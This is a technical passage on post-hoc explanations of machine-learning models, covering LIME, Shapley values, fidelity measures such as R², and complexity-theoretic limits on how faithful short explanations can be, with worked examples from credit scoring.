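# Post-hoc explanations as simplified models: approximation error, model complexity and faithfulness

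## Post-hoc explanations and how their error is measured

A post-hoc explanation is a description of a trained machine-learning model, made without changing the model. People want such descriptions because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, have too many parts for anyone to follow. A useful description has to be simpler than the model, so it usually leaves out some of the model's behaviour. How much it leaves out depends on the model and the inputs one cares about.

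A US creditor that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires that these "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered", and adds that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A bank whose model uses a hundred measurements of a person's finances must therefore reduce its explanation to a few reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a way to do this. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve and divides the difference between the two scores among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues note that the division is straightforward when each feature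 affects the score separately, but not when features interact.

The bank's model is the target model, written f. It takes an input x with d features and returns a number f(x), here a score for the risk of default. A surrogate, written g, is a simpler model that imitates f and that people use in its place to explain its outputs. The approximation error is the average or maximum difference between the outputs of f and g over a stated set of inputs.

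A local explanation covers one input or its surroundings (such as one applicant and similar people), while a global explanation covers the whole input space. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) built both kinds in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, using logic programs as surrogates for neural networks that had learned people's preferences among recipes. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) defines a local explanation as a simple function that approximates f in a specified neighbourhood of x. Whoever makes the explanation chooses the family of simple functions and the neighbourhood, and an error figure means little unless both are stated.

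A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. As Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out, a surrogate returns predictions that one can set beside those of f, and a bare list of attributions does not. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, closed that gap for a large class of methods by reading the list as a small model in its own right:

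g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Here each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the feature's attribution. The explanation is additive, meaning that its output is the sum of the contributions of individual features. It has no term for interactions, in which the combined effect of several features differs from the sum of their separate effects.

### LIME and Shapley values

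The best-known recipe for a local surrogate is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It needs nothing from the target model except its outputs. The algorithm first perturbs x, making many altered copies (with random words deleted from a text, or random patches of an image greyed out), and runs f on each. It then weights every copy z by its proximity to x, usually by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Last, it fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the weighted outputs. The coefficients of that model are the explanation. As a formula, LIME picks the g that minimises

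L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where πₓ is the proximity weighting. L is the unfaithfulness of g near x, in practice the weighted sum of the squared differences between f and g over the perturbed copies. Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated explanations, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. In their text experiments Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any explanation with more than K words, which is much the same device as a cap of four reasons on a loan refusal.

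Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. If f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some behaviour also cannot be expressed in the terms the explanation uses. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can convey that, because the tone is in every patch.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a jointly earned payoff among the players. In machine learning the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(J) be the output when only the features in the set J are known. The Shapley value of feature j is

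φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

with the sum running over all sets J that do not contain j. The second bracket is the change in output when j joins J. The first is the share of all d! possible orders of adding features in which exactly the members of J come before j. So φⱼ is the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders. SHAP is the family of methods that compute or estimate these values, and since the number of sets doubles with every added feature, the computing can be expensive.

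*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small loan example. A short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. In half of all possible orders, the short history is added after the high utilisation and contributes 4; in the other half it is added before and contributes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, as is that of utilisation. The four values sum to 9.5, the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference. A notice listing the two factors with the largest Shapley values would give delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than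 correcting either factor on the notice.

The formula also does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common answers: substitute a fixed reference value, average over values drawn from the data, or average only over values compatible with the known features. The two kinds of averaging agree when the features are independent and otherwise generally give different Shapley values for the same model and person. The fact that the contributions add up exactly does not show which answer is right. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) states that, in credit, exact addition shows that the allocation accounts for the chosen contrast between applicant and reference, but not that the reference was appropriate.

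LIME and SHAP have different origins but are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear regression on perturbed inputs returns the Shapley values under a particular weighting of those inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear surrogate to f, differing only in the neighbourhood and in the loss they minimise. General results about linear approximation therefore apply to all of them.

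### One curve and one line

The simplest case has a single feature. Let f(x) = (c/2)x², a parabola with curvature c, and let the neighbourhood be the interval from −r to r. The curve rises from 0 in the middle to c·r²/2 at both ends, if c is positive. A flat line at height c·r²/4 differs from the curve by c·r²/4 in the middle and at each end.

No other line has a smaller maximum error. The error at x is e(x) = f(x) − g(x). For any straight line g, e(−r) + e(r) − 2e(0) equals c·r², because the terms in g cancel. This sum contains four errors, counting the middle one twice, so at least one must have size c·r²/4 or larger. Doubling the curvature doubles this minimum, and halving the window quarters it. Adding a slope to the curve doesn't change the minimum, since the line can take on the same slope.

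Shrinking the window therefore reduces the error quickly, but the explanation then covers a smaller range of cases. An explanation that is almost exact for people almost identical to the applicant is little help in working out what would have happened if she had owed half as much. Curvature also limits how well an explanation for one case applies to the next, because the slope of the parabola at x is cx and so changes by c for every unit change in x. Subhash and colleagues also connect the stability of explanations to the curvature of f.

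Models made of decision trees are harder to approximate with a straight line than the parabola, because their output is flat and then jumps. If a jump of height h lies inside the window, every straight line has an error of at least h/2 on one side of the jump. Shrinking the window does not lower this minimum until the jump falls outside it.

### Four meanings of complexity

Curvature is only one thing people mean when they call a model complex. At least four properties go by that name:

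- description length, the amount of text or code it takes to write the function down in full (for a decision tree, roughly the number of leaves);
- strength of interactions, how much of the output depends on features jointly;
- roughness, how sharply the output changes between nearby inputs, whether through curvature, steep slopes or jumps;
- size, the number of layers and parameters.

A model can be complex in one sense and simple in another. The function sin(1000x) takes ten characters to write but is very rough. The product of two features is short and smooth, but no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce it. A model that adds up a thousand irregular curves, one per feature, has a very long description but no interactions. A neural network with a million parameters can compute a straight line. So a finding that explanations get worse "as models get more complex" can be true for one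 sense of complexity and false for another, and a deeper network need not be harder to explain than a shallow one.

Sometimes one number limits two of these properties. For example, a decision tree of depth k has at most 2ᵏ leaves, and at most k features can interact along any path through it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) measures the complexity of trees by their depth, and that of smooth functions by bounds on their gradients and curvature. The penalty Ω in LIME's objective measures the complexity of the explanation rather than of the model being explained.

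### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the target model does or computes. Fidelity is one measure of it: how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the target model on stated inputs. A common score for fidelity is R², which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compute on perturbed copies of the input:

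R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f̄ is the mean of the target model's outputs on those copies. A perfect match scores 1. A surrogate that does no better than the constant f̄ scores 0, and a worse one goes negative, without limit.

R² is a ratio, and it can mislead about the size of the error. On the parabola, with inputs spread evenly from −r to r, the line with the least squared error is flat and R² is exactly 0, however gentle the curve and however narrow the window. Adding a linear term to give x + x²/2 on the interval from −1 to 1 raises R² to about 0.94, although the best line's error stays exactly the same. A fairly high R² can also hide the error that matters. In the loan example, with all sixteen combinations of the four factors weighted equally, the Shapley surrogate reaches an R² of about 0.71 but assigns the credit history half the effect that correcting it would have.

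The score also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Perturbed inputs may not resemble any real case, and real cases vary by place. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be reasonable in North America but is not in Australia.

One can compare slopes instead of outputs. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) defines the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the target model and those of the smoother model that an explanation implicitly describes, summed over the inputs. For the parabola and its flat line, the gap is 2c²r³/3, so doubling the curvature quadruples it. The gap also depends on the dataset, so gaps from two datasets are not comparable without rescaling.

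A neural network's outputs and slopes don't show how it computes its answer, and two models can give the same output for every test input while computing it differently. To make claims about a network's internal computation, researchers build a replacement model, which is a copy of the network with some internal parts replaced by more readable approximations.

A stricter test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Han and colleagues propose one such check, called model recovery. If the target model is linear, for example, an explanation method that fits linear surrogates should return that same model. A method that fails is flawed, but passing is weaker evidence because models with known answers tend to be simple. When features interact, the known answer may not be a single number per feature. The short credit history contributes 2 if the joint effect is divided between the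 features, but 4 if its contribution is measured by how much correcting it would change the model's output.

When the correct explanation of a large model's output is unknown, the usual test is to delete features. If the explanation is right, deleting the features it ranks highest should lower the output quickly. In an image, the deleted parts have to be replaced with something, such as noise, a constant value or a local average. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than fifteen attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with an image classifier, ResNet50, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the choice of replacement.

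They proved that the problem arises even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that rank features by that product score best. If random noise is added to the feature instead, the output changes by the weight times the noise, and methods that rank by the weight alone score best. Among the fillers they tested, those that removed more information also made the image less like anything the classifier had seen, so a fall in the output may only reflect how unusual the image is.

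Even with a fixed filler for deleted features, different explanations score best on different tests. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20, and compare three attributions for it. One test measures how well the attributions predict the drop in output when each feature is deleted on its own. Another keeps only the two top-ranked features, which should preserve the output, and a third deletes those two, which should eliminate it.

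| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Mean squared error on single deletions (low is good) | Drop when only the top two remain (low is good) | Drop when the top two go (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature, but its two chosen features alone retain only 1 point of the 20. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement unless it specifies what the explanation claims about the model. That seems right for loans, where listing the factors with the largest shares of the score is a different claim from listing the factors most worth correcting, so a test of one is a poor test of the other.

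A reader may also learn nothing about other cases from an accurate explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out more of the model's possible behaviors on other inputs than the prediction alone does.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

None of these tests measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. It is trained to sound like a person with good reasons, and nothing ties those reasons to the decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Language models raise the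 same problem because they produce fluent reasons on request. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess the faithfulness of such reasons only through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models.

An explanation that is faithful to the model but gives implausible reasons can be more valuable than a plausible but unfaithful one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out texts. LIME attributed one of the classifier's predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with either subject, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could have learned to rely on it.

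## Proofs that a shorter description must differ from the model

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. In this section, "complexity" means this description length, except in the part on smooth functions, where roughness also matters. Take a function of 20 yes-or-no features that returns "yes" when most of them are "yes". A full table of its outputs has 1,048,576 entries, but one line of code computes it. If coin tosses determine the entries instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than the table can reproduce it, because there are far more possible tables than short programs.

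The choice of programming language makes little difference to K(f), because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes K(f) by at most a constant. No program can compute K(f) in general, which is a more serious limitation. Finding a short program for f proves that K(f) is small, but failing to find one does not prove that K(f) is large.

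Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses K to ask how good the best explanation of a given length can be. An explanation is here any function g that approximates f, and k is a limit on its length:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error between f and any g with K(g) ≤ k

The error can be an average or a maximum, and ε_f(k) never increases as k grows. Length is a generous test of simplicity, since a short program can still be unreadable, but this does not weaken a proof that short explanations fail. Because g may be any program, a lower bound on ε_f(k) applies to any linear formula, decision tree or rule list that fits into k bits. Explanations restricted to one of those forms often have larger errors.

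### One guaranteed difference

Suppose g agrees with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g).

Any explanation g with K(g) < K(f) therefore gives a different output from f on at least one input. Rao calls this the complexity gap theorem. The theorem guarantees only one such input. For example, a model with 100 yes-or-no features might approve every applicant except those with one arbitrary combination of answers. Describing the model takes about 100 bits, because the description has to name the combination. The explanation "it approves everyone" is much shorter and is wrong on only one of about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

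That combination may never occur in practice. Rao states that a shorter explanation must also have a positive average error, but the average error can be zero when the average leaves some inputs out. For example, if only one input ever occurs, an explanation that always returns f's output for that input has zero average error, however complicated f is on other inputs.

Rao also gives a minimum for the largest error, which is the distance from an output of f to the nearest other possible output. For yes-or-no outputs this distance is 1, because an answer is either right or wrong. If a model returns a real number, such as a probability of default, other possible outputs are arbitrarily close, so the minimum is zero.

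### Random yes-or-no functions

A counting argument can show that the error must be large. Let f have n yes-or-no features, so that there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and let a fair coin decide each output. If each explanation is a program of at most k bits, there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ explanations to consider.

Any one of them, fixed before the coin tosses, agrees with f on about half the inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent tosses strays from its mean, puts the chance of agreement on three quarters or more at no higher than e^(−2ⁿ/8), which equals about 2^(−0.18·2ⁿ). The chance that at least one explanation does this well is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so it is below

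2ᵏ⁺¹ · 2^(−0.18·2ⁿ)

This is very small when k is somewhat below 0.18·2ⁿ. For n = 10, the full table has 1,024 bits, and with probability at least 1,023 in 1,024, every explanation of up to 173 bits is wrong on more than a quarter of the inputs.

Rao makes a much stronger claim, that the average error is at least 1/4 for every k up to about 2ⁿ − n, which is nearly the whole table. The union bound does not prove this. There are about 2^(2ⁿ − n) explanations of that length, and multiplying by 2^(−0.18·2ⁿ) gives a number far above 1, which places no limit on a probability. The claim is also false for large n. A program that stores three quarters of the table and answers "no" to everything else takes about 0.75·2ⁿ bits and errs on only about an eighth of the inputs.

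The true threshold comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress data if some errors are acceptable. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, ask how many bits it takes to describe a string of N bits if a fraction δ of them may come out wrong. The table of a yes-or-no function is such a string, and the wrong bits are the inputs on which the explanation errs. For a string that nobody can compress, the answer is about N(1 − H(δ)), where

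H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

The formula comes from counting tables. About 2^(N·H(δ)) tables lie within error δ of any given table, so roughly 2^(N(1 − H(δ))) well-chosen tables are enough for every possible table to be within error δ of at least one of them. Identifying that one takes N(1 − H(δ)) bits.

| Share of inputs on which the explanation errs | Length needed, as a share of the full table |
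|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 40% | 3% |

For an error of 1/4 the threshold is thus about 0.19·2ⁿ, just above the 0.18·2ⁿ that the counting argument reaches.

Trained models are not random tables, though. K(f) cannot be much larger than the file that stores the model. A network of 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 56 billion bits, while the table of a function with 36 yes-or-no features has almost 69 billion entries. A network of this size therefore cannot compute a typical random function of 36 or more features. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may resemble random functions in some regions of their input space, but this would have to be shown for the model in question.

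For functions that are neither random nor trivial, the error can fall in many ways as the description gets longer. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that almost any curve, within wide limits, is the error curve of some string. In one of their examples, the error falls gradually to 1/3 as the description grows to about 8% of the string's length, then drops abruptly to 1/6. They also report an experiment with a small picture of a cross with random noise added. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits, but a description of about 250 bits gave the original cross with three wrong pixels. Extra bits beyond those 250 mostly described noise.

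To support choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error, Rao offers the result that, for any smooth function with a finite description, there is a length beyond which each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the bit before it. This is trivially true, because the error is zero from K(f) bits onwards. For yes-or-no tables, at least, the error can drop sharply below K(f) bits, so someone who stops because the last few bits reduced it only slightly may stop just before a large improvement.

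### Smooth functions and the number of features

Many models return numbers that change gradually with their inputs. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. L therefore limits the function's steepness, which is one form of roughness.

Rao first gives an upper bound on the length of explanation that such a function needs. Suppose there are d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Cutting each axis into m equal parts gives m^d cells, and the explanation reports the value of f at the centre of each cell. No point is farther than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). For a fixed number of features and a permitted error δ, the length is of the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ). Another description might be shorter, so this bound does not show that high-dimensional models need long explanations.

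To rule that out, Rao states that for every L-Lipschitz function, every explanation of at most k bits has a maximum error of at least some constant times L/2^(k/d). A function that returns 0.5 everywhere is a counterexample, since it is L-Lipschitz for any L and a very short program computes it exactly. The proof wrongly assumes that f varies within a region as much as the Lipschitz condition allows. Even if the formula were correct, it would not support exponential growth, because solving it for k gives a length of about d·log₂(L/δ), which grows only in proportion to the number of features.

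A sound version of the argument uses functions made of cones, one in each of the m^d cells. Each cone has its tip at the centre of its cell and a height of L/(2m), and slopes at the steepest permitted rate, so it reaches zero at or before the cell's edge. Each cone can point up or down, which gives 2^(m^d) different functions, all of them L-Lipschitz. An explanation with a maximum error below L/(2m) must have the right sign at every tip, so no explanation can serve for two different functions. Fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations have at most k bits, so k must be at least m^d for every function to have its own explanation.

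At least one function therefore needs a description of about m^d bits for an error below L/(2m). With L = 1 and m = 10, an error below 0.05 can require about 100 bits for two features and 10 billion for ten. All but about one in a thousand of these functions need at least m^d − 10 bits.

The permitted error matters as much as the number of features. For an error just below 0.25, the bumps can be larger and m is 2, so the construction yields a minimum of only 1,024 bits for ten features. The flat explanation "zero everywhere" already achieves an error of exactly 0.05 on the functions for which any smaller error requires 10 billion bits. The proof also concerns only the hardest functions of a given steepness. A particular ten-feature model may be linear, in which case eleven numbers describe it completely.

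Real data also tend to fill only a small part of the input space. Rao shows that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the function is smooth, the surface's dimension replaces d in the expression for a sufficient explanation length. In Rao's example, the data have 1,000 features but lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. Such an explanation is accurate only on inputs that resemble the data, and LIME's perturbed copies may not.

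### Explanation length and the difficulty of the task

So far f could be any function, regardless of how well it performed a task. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask whether a model that performs well in a complicated environment can have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

Their model receives an input x and assigns a probability Q(y | x) to each possible output y, as language models and image generators do. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpreter program can compute these probabilities from it to any desired precision. The weights and code of an open model are together completely faithful in this sense, but nobody can read the weights. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading English non-fiction around the clock would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, the 56 billion bits of a 7-billion-parameter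 model would take fourteen years.

For every input and output they prove that

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − c

The first term is the prediction loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the output that occurred. ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on x. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

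The proof uses the explanation as part of a message that communicates y to someone who already has x. The message consists of the explanation, from which the receiver computes the model's probabilities, followed by a codeword for y. A standard code gives likely outputs short codewords, and the one for y has about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The message and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

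Suzuki and Wang average over the inputs and outputs that the model encounters and derive what they call a quadrilemma. Four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex (C(y | x) is large on average), the model performs well (its loss is small), the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

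The inequality forces explanations to be long when the right answers contain fixed information that no short program can derive from the question, such as memorised facts. Suzuki and Wang give the example of an environment in which the right output is always the same long, patternless string. A good model produces the string with certainty and has no loss, so its explanation must be about as long as the string. A long series of coin tosses also has a large C(y | x), but even a perfect model has an equally large loss, and "each toss is fair" fully explains that model.

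A complicated rule behind the environment does not by itself force a good model to have a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang prove that the exact probabilities in an environment can take arbitrarily many bits to describe even though a model with a short explanation comes as close as one likes to the best possible loss. Their construction shifts a tiny amount of probability between two outputs, one of which is very hard to describe. This makes the exact rule very long but hardly affects predictions.

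The length of the output y also limits how large the minimum can be. C(y | x) can exceed that length by no more than a constant, because a program can simply contain y. For a model that only answers yes or no, the right-hand side is at most a constant, so the inequality sets no useful minimum on the length of an explanation. For a chatbot's answer of 1,000 characters, at 7 bits each, the right-hand side is at most about 7,000 bits, while the model's weights contain billions. Suzuki and Wang note that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the one for any single input, but this gives the global explanation only the same small minimum. Treating thousands of questions as one long input would raise the minimum, since one explanation would then have to account for all the answers.

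How high it would go for human language is unknown. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesize that no short program can generate good text, because historically good text generation had to wait for large models. Their theorem doesn't cover explanations that are almost completely faithful. An explanation that gets one probability wrong by a millionth fails their definition, and they leave a measure of partial faithfulness to future work. The theorem also doesn't account for running time. A short program may have to run for an impractically long time before it yields anything about a given input.

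### Large networks that compute simple functions

Rao states a theorem that would settle how explanation error depends on a model's size. The error is supposedly at least proportional to C(f)^α / C(g)^β, where α and β are positive and C(f) and C(g) are practical measures of the size of the model and the explanation, such as the number of nodes in a tree or weights in a network. A larger model would then have a larger minimum error for an explanation of the same size.

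The proof reverses the sign of an exponent. In the proof, the smallest distance between outputs is supposed to shrink as the model grows, in proportion to C(f)^(−γ), but the later steps use C(f)^γ, which grows. The theorem is false even with the sign corrected, because it has simple counterexamples. A network with a billion weights returns zero for every input if the weights in its last layer are all zero, and the explanation "it always returns zero" has no error. The size of a network gives an upper bound on K(f) but no lower bound. Rao's own framework includes this case, since a function with K(f) ≤ k always has an exact explanation of at most k bits.

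Training rarely produces a network that returns zero for every input, but it could well produce a large network whose function has a much shorter description than its weights. Compressing the network is one way to look for such a description. Success shows that K(f) is small, but failure leaves the question open because K(f) is uncomputable.

The same gap weakens Rao's regulatory trilemma, which says that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao argues that a sufficiently capable model has a larger K(f) than any person can take in, so every understandable explanation has an error, which eventually stops being negligible. But the minimum error in the proof is again the smallest distance between two outputs, which does not grow with K(f). For the model that rejects a single combination of answers, adding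 features makes the description longer but makes the average error of "it approves everyone" even smaller.

A weaker statement is still true: no rule can guarantee a short explanation with a small error for every possible model, because a model could be a random table or a bump function. A particular bank's model may or may not resemble these. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, may conflict with the demand for accuracy. But the wording Rao quotes sets no limit on an explanation's error, and without one there is no contradiction to prove. Rao's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the trilemma, is that a rule should state how long an explanation may be and how much error it may have, and that an auditor and an affected customer may need different limits.

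### Describing only a neighbourhood

An explanation can also be shorter because it covers fewer inputs. A global explanation can serve as a local one in any neighbourhood, so the best local explanation of a given length has a maximum error no larger than that of the best global one. Rao claims that for an L-Lipschitz function, a local explanation with error δ within a distance r of the input needs a length on the order of only log(Lr/δ), in contrast to the exponential growth for global explanations.

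The proof works when r is at most δ/L. For example, if L = 1 and the permitted error δ is 0.05, the model's output changes by at most 0.05 within a distance of 0.05 from the centre. An explanation that states the output at the centre then stays within the permitted error, however many features there are, but it only repeats the prediction.

For wider neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into small parts and describes a program that finds the part containing an input and returns that part's constant. Rao counts the bits for r, δ and L but leaves out those for the constants, which the program also needs. The bumps show that these extra bits can be unavoidable. With ten features and cells 0.1 wide, a cube only two cells wide contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bumps. Some function therefore needs about 1,024 bits for an error below 0.05 within that cube, whereas by Rao's formula a few bits would be enough.

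Local explanations do better if the model's slope also changes slowly, which is not true of the bumps because they have sharp tips. Suppose the curvature of f is at most 1 in every direction. A linear explanation that matches the value and slopes of f at the centre then has an error of at most r²/2 within a distance r, so the error stays within 0.05 up to a distance of about 0.32. For ten features, the explanation consists of eleven numbers, and each further feature adds one. This result justifies local linear methods such as LIME better than the logarithmic formula does, but it requires a limit on curvature, which models made of decision trees don't satisfy.

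Local explanations that together cover the whole space can be as long, in total, as a global explanation. In the ten-feature example with bumps, covering the space takes 5¹⁰ cubes, or almost 9.8 million. At 1,024 bits per cube, the local explanations total 10 billion bits, the same as a global explanation.

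## Proofs about what additive and rule-based explanations leave out

Limits on description length apply even when an explanation can be any computer program. But the explanations people read are mostly sums of single-feature contributions or small sets of rules, and these can fail even on models with very short descriptions. For sums, the relevant complexity is the strength of interactions between features. For rules, this section measures complexity by the depth of a decision tree, which is the largest number of tests it applies to any one input.

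### Splitting a function into effects

Any function of d features equals a constant, plus an effect for each single feature, plus an effect for each pair, and so on up to one effect of all d features together:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Such a sum is a functional decomposition. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe the standard way to compute it, which goes back to Hoeffding (1948). The constant f₀ is the average output. To find the effect of a group of features, one holds those features fixed, averages f over the others, and subtracts f₀ and the effects of every smaller group within the group.

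When the features are independent, every effect averages to zero over each of its own features. Different effects are then uncorrelated, and the variance of f is the sum of their variances. The best additive explanation is the constant plus the single-feature effects, because the interactions are uncorrelated with any function of a single feature. Its average squared error is the variance of all the interactions, which is the sum of Var(f_S) over all groups S of two or more features. The single-feature effects can be curves of any shape, so roughness alone causes no error, although it does when the surrogate has to be a straight line.

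For example, let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the model be

f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Averaging over x₂ leaves 3x₁, and averaging over x₁ leaves 2x₂. The remaining 2x₁x₂ is the pair effect. The three effects have variances of 9, 4 and 4. The best additive explanation, 3x₁ + 2x₂, accounts for 13 of the total variance of 17, so its R² is about 0.76. Its output differs from the model's by exactly 2 at every input.

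If the model also contains the term 2x₁x₂x₃, where x₃ is a third feature of the same kind, the total variance rises to 21. The additive explanation still accounts for 13 of this, so R² falls to 0.62. For a pure product such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃, the best additive explanation is zero everywhere and R² is 0.

*midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) presents software that uses least squares to fit a sum of single-feature and pair effects to a model's predictions. The software reports the share of the variance that the sum misses, 1 − R². An additive explanation of the two-feature model misses 4/17 of the variance, or about 0.24.

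An explanation with a low R² can still be right on most inputs. Suppose a model has ten such features and returns 1 if all of them are +1 and 0 otherwise. The best additive explanation has an R² of only about 0.01, yet the explanation "it always returns 0" is right on 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs. The model's output hardly varies, and almost all of its variation comes from interactions.

The best additive explanation changes when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ agree 90% of the time, so the product x₁x₂ is usually 1. The best additive explanation of the same model is then 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.6, with an R² of 0.94. It is now off by 0.4 when the features agree and by 3.6 when they disagree. An explanation can therefore have a higher R² on typical data but larger errors on unusual cases.

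Fumagalli and colleagues point out that correlation between features also prevents a simple division of variance among the effects, because the effects become correlated with each other. Averaging only over values compatible with the features held fixed can give even a purely linear model a pair effect. Hooker proposed a more general decomposition in 2007, but it is hard to compute. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) covers models whose features take a limited set of values, such as a network whose input is a handwritten digit made up of 784 black or white pixels.

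### How Shapley values divide an interaction

At the input (1, 1) the two-feature model returns 7. If an unknown feature is averaged out, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 3, which add up to the output. Each value is the feature's own effect plus half of the pair effect, so x₁ gets 3 + 1 = 4 and x₂ gets 2 + 1 = 3. In general, a Shapley value includes an equal share of every interaction the feature takes part in, so an interaction of three features adds a third of its size to each feature's value.

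Flipping x₁ to −1 lowers the output by 10, from 7 to −3. A reader who took the 4 as a fixed effect of x₁, which becomes −4 after the flip, would predict a drop of 8. The other 2 comes from the half of the interaction that the explanation credited to x₂, which the flip also reverses.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, conclude that one cannot tell from a model's Shapley values at one input whether it has any interactions. The model 4x₁ + 3x₂ has none, but a model with interactions can have the same Shapley values at (1, 1). A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions, because its shares of them can cancel. In 2x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley value of x₁ is 2/2 − 3/3 = 0, yet changing x₁ to −1 changes the output from −1 to 1. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that common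 local explanations are uninformative without assumptions about the model.

### Eight methods and their neighbourhoods

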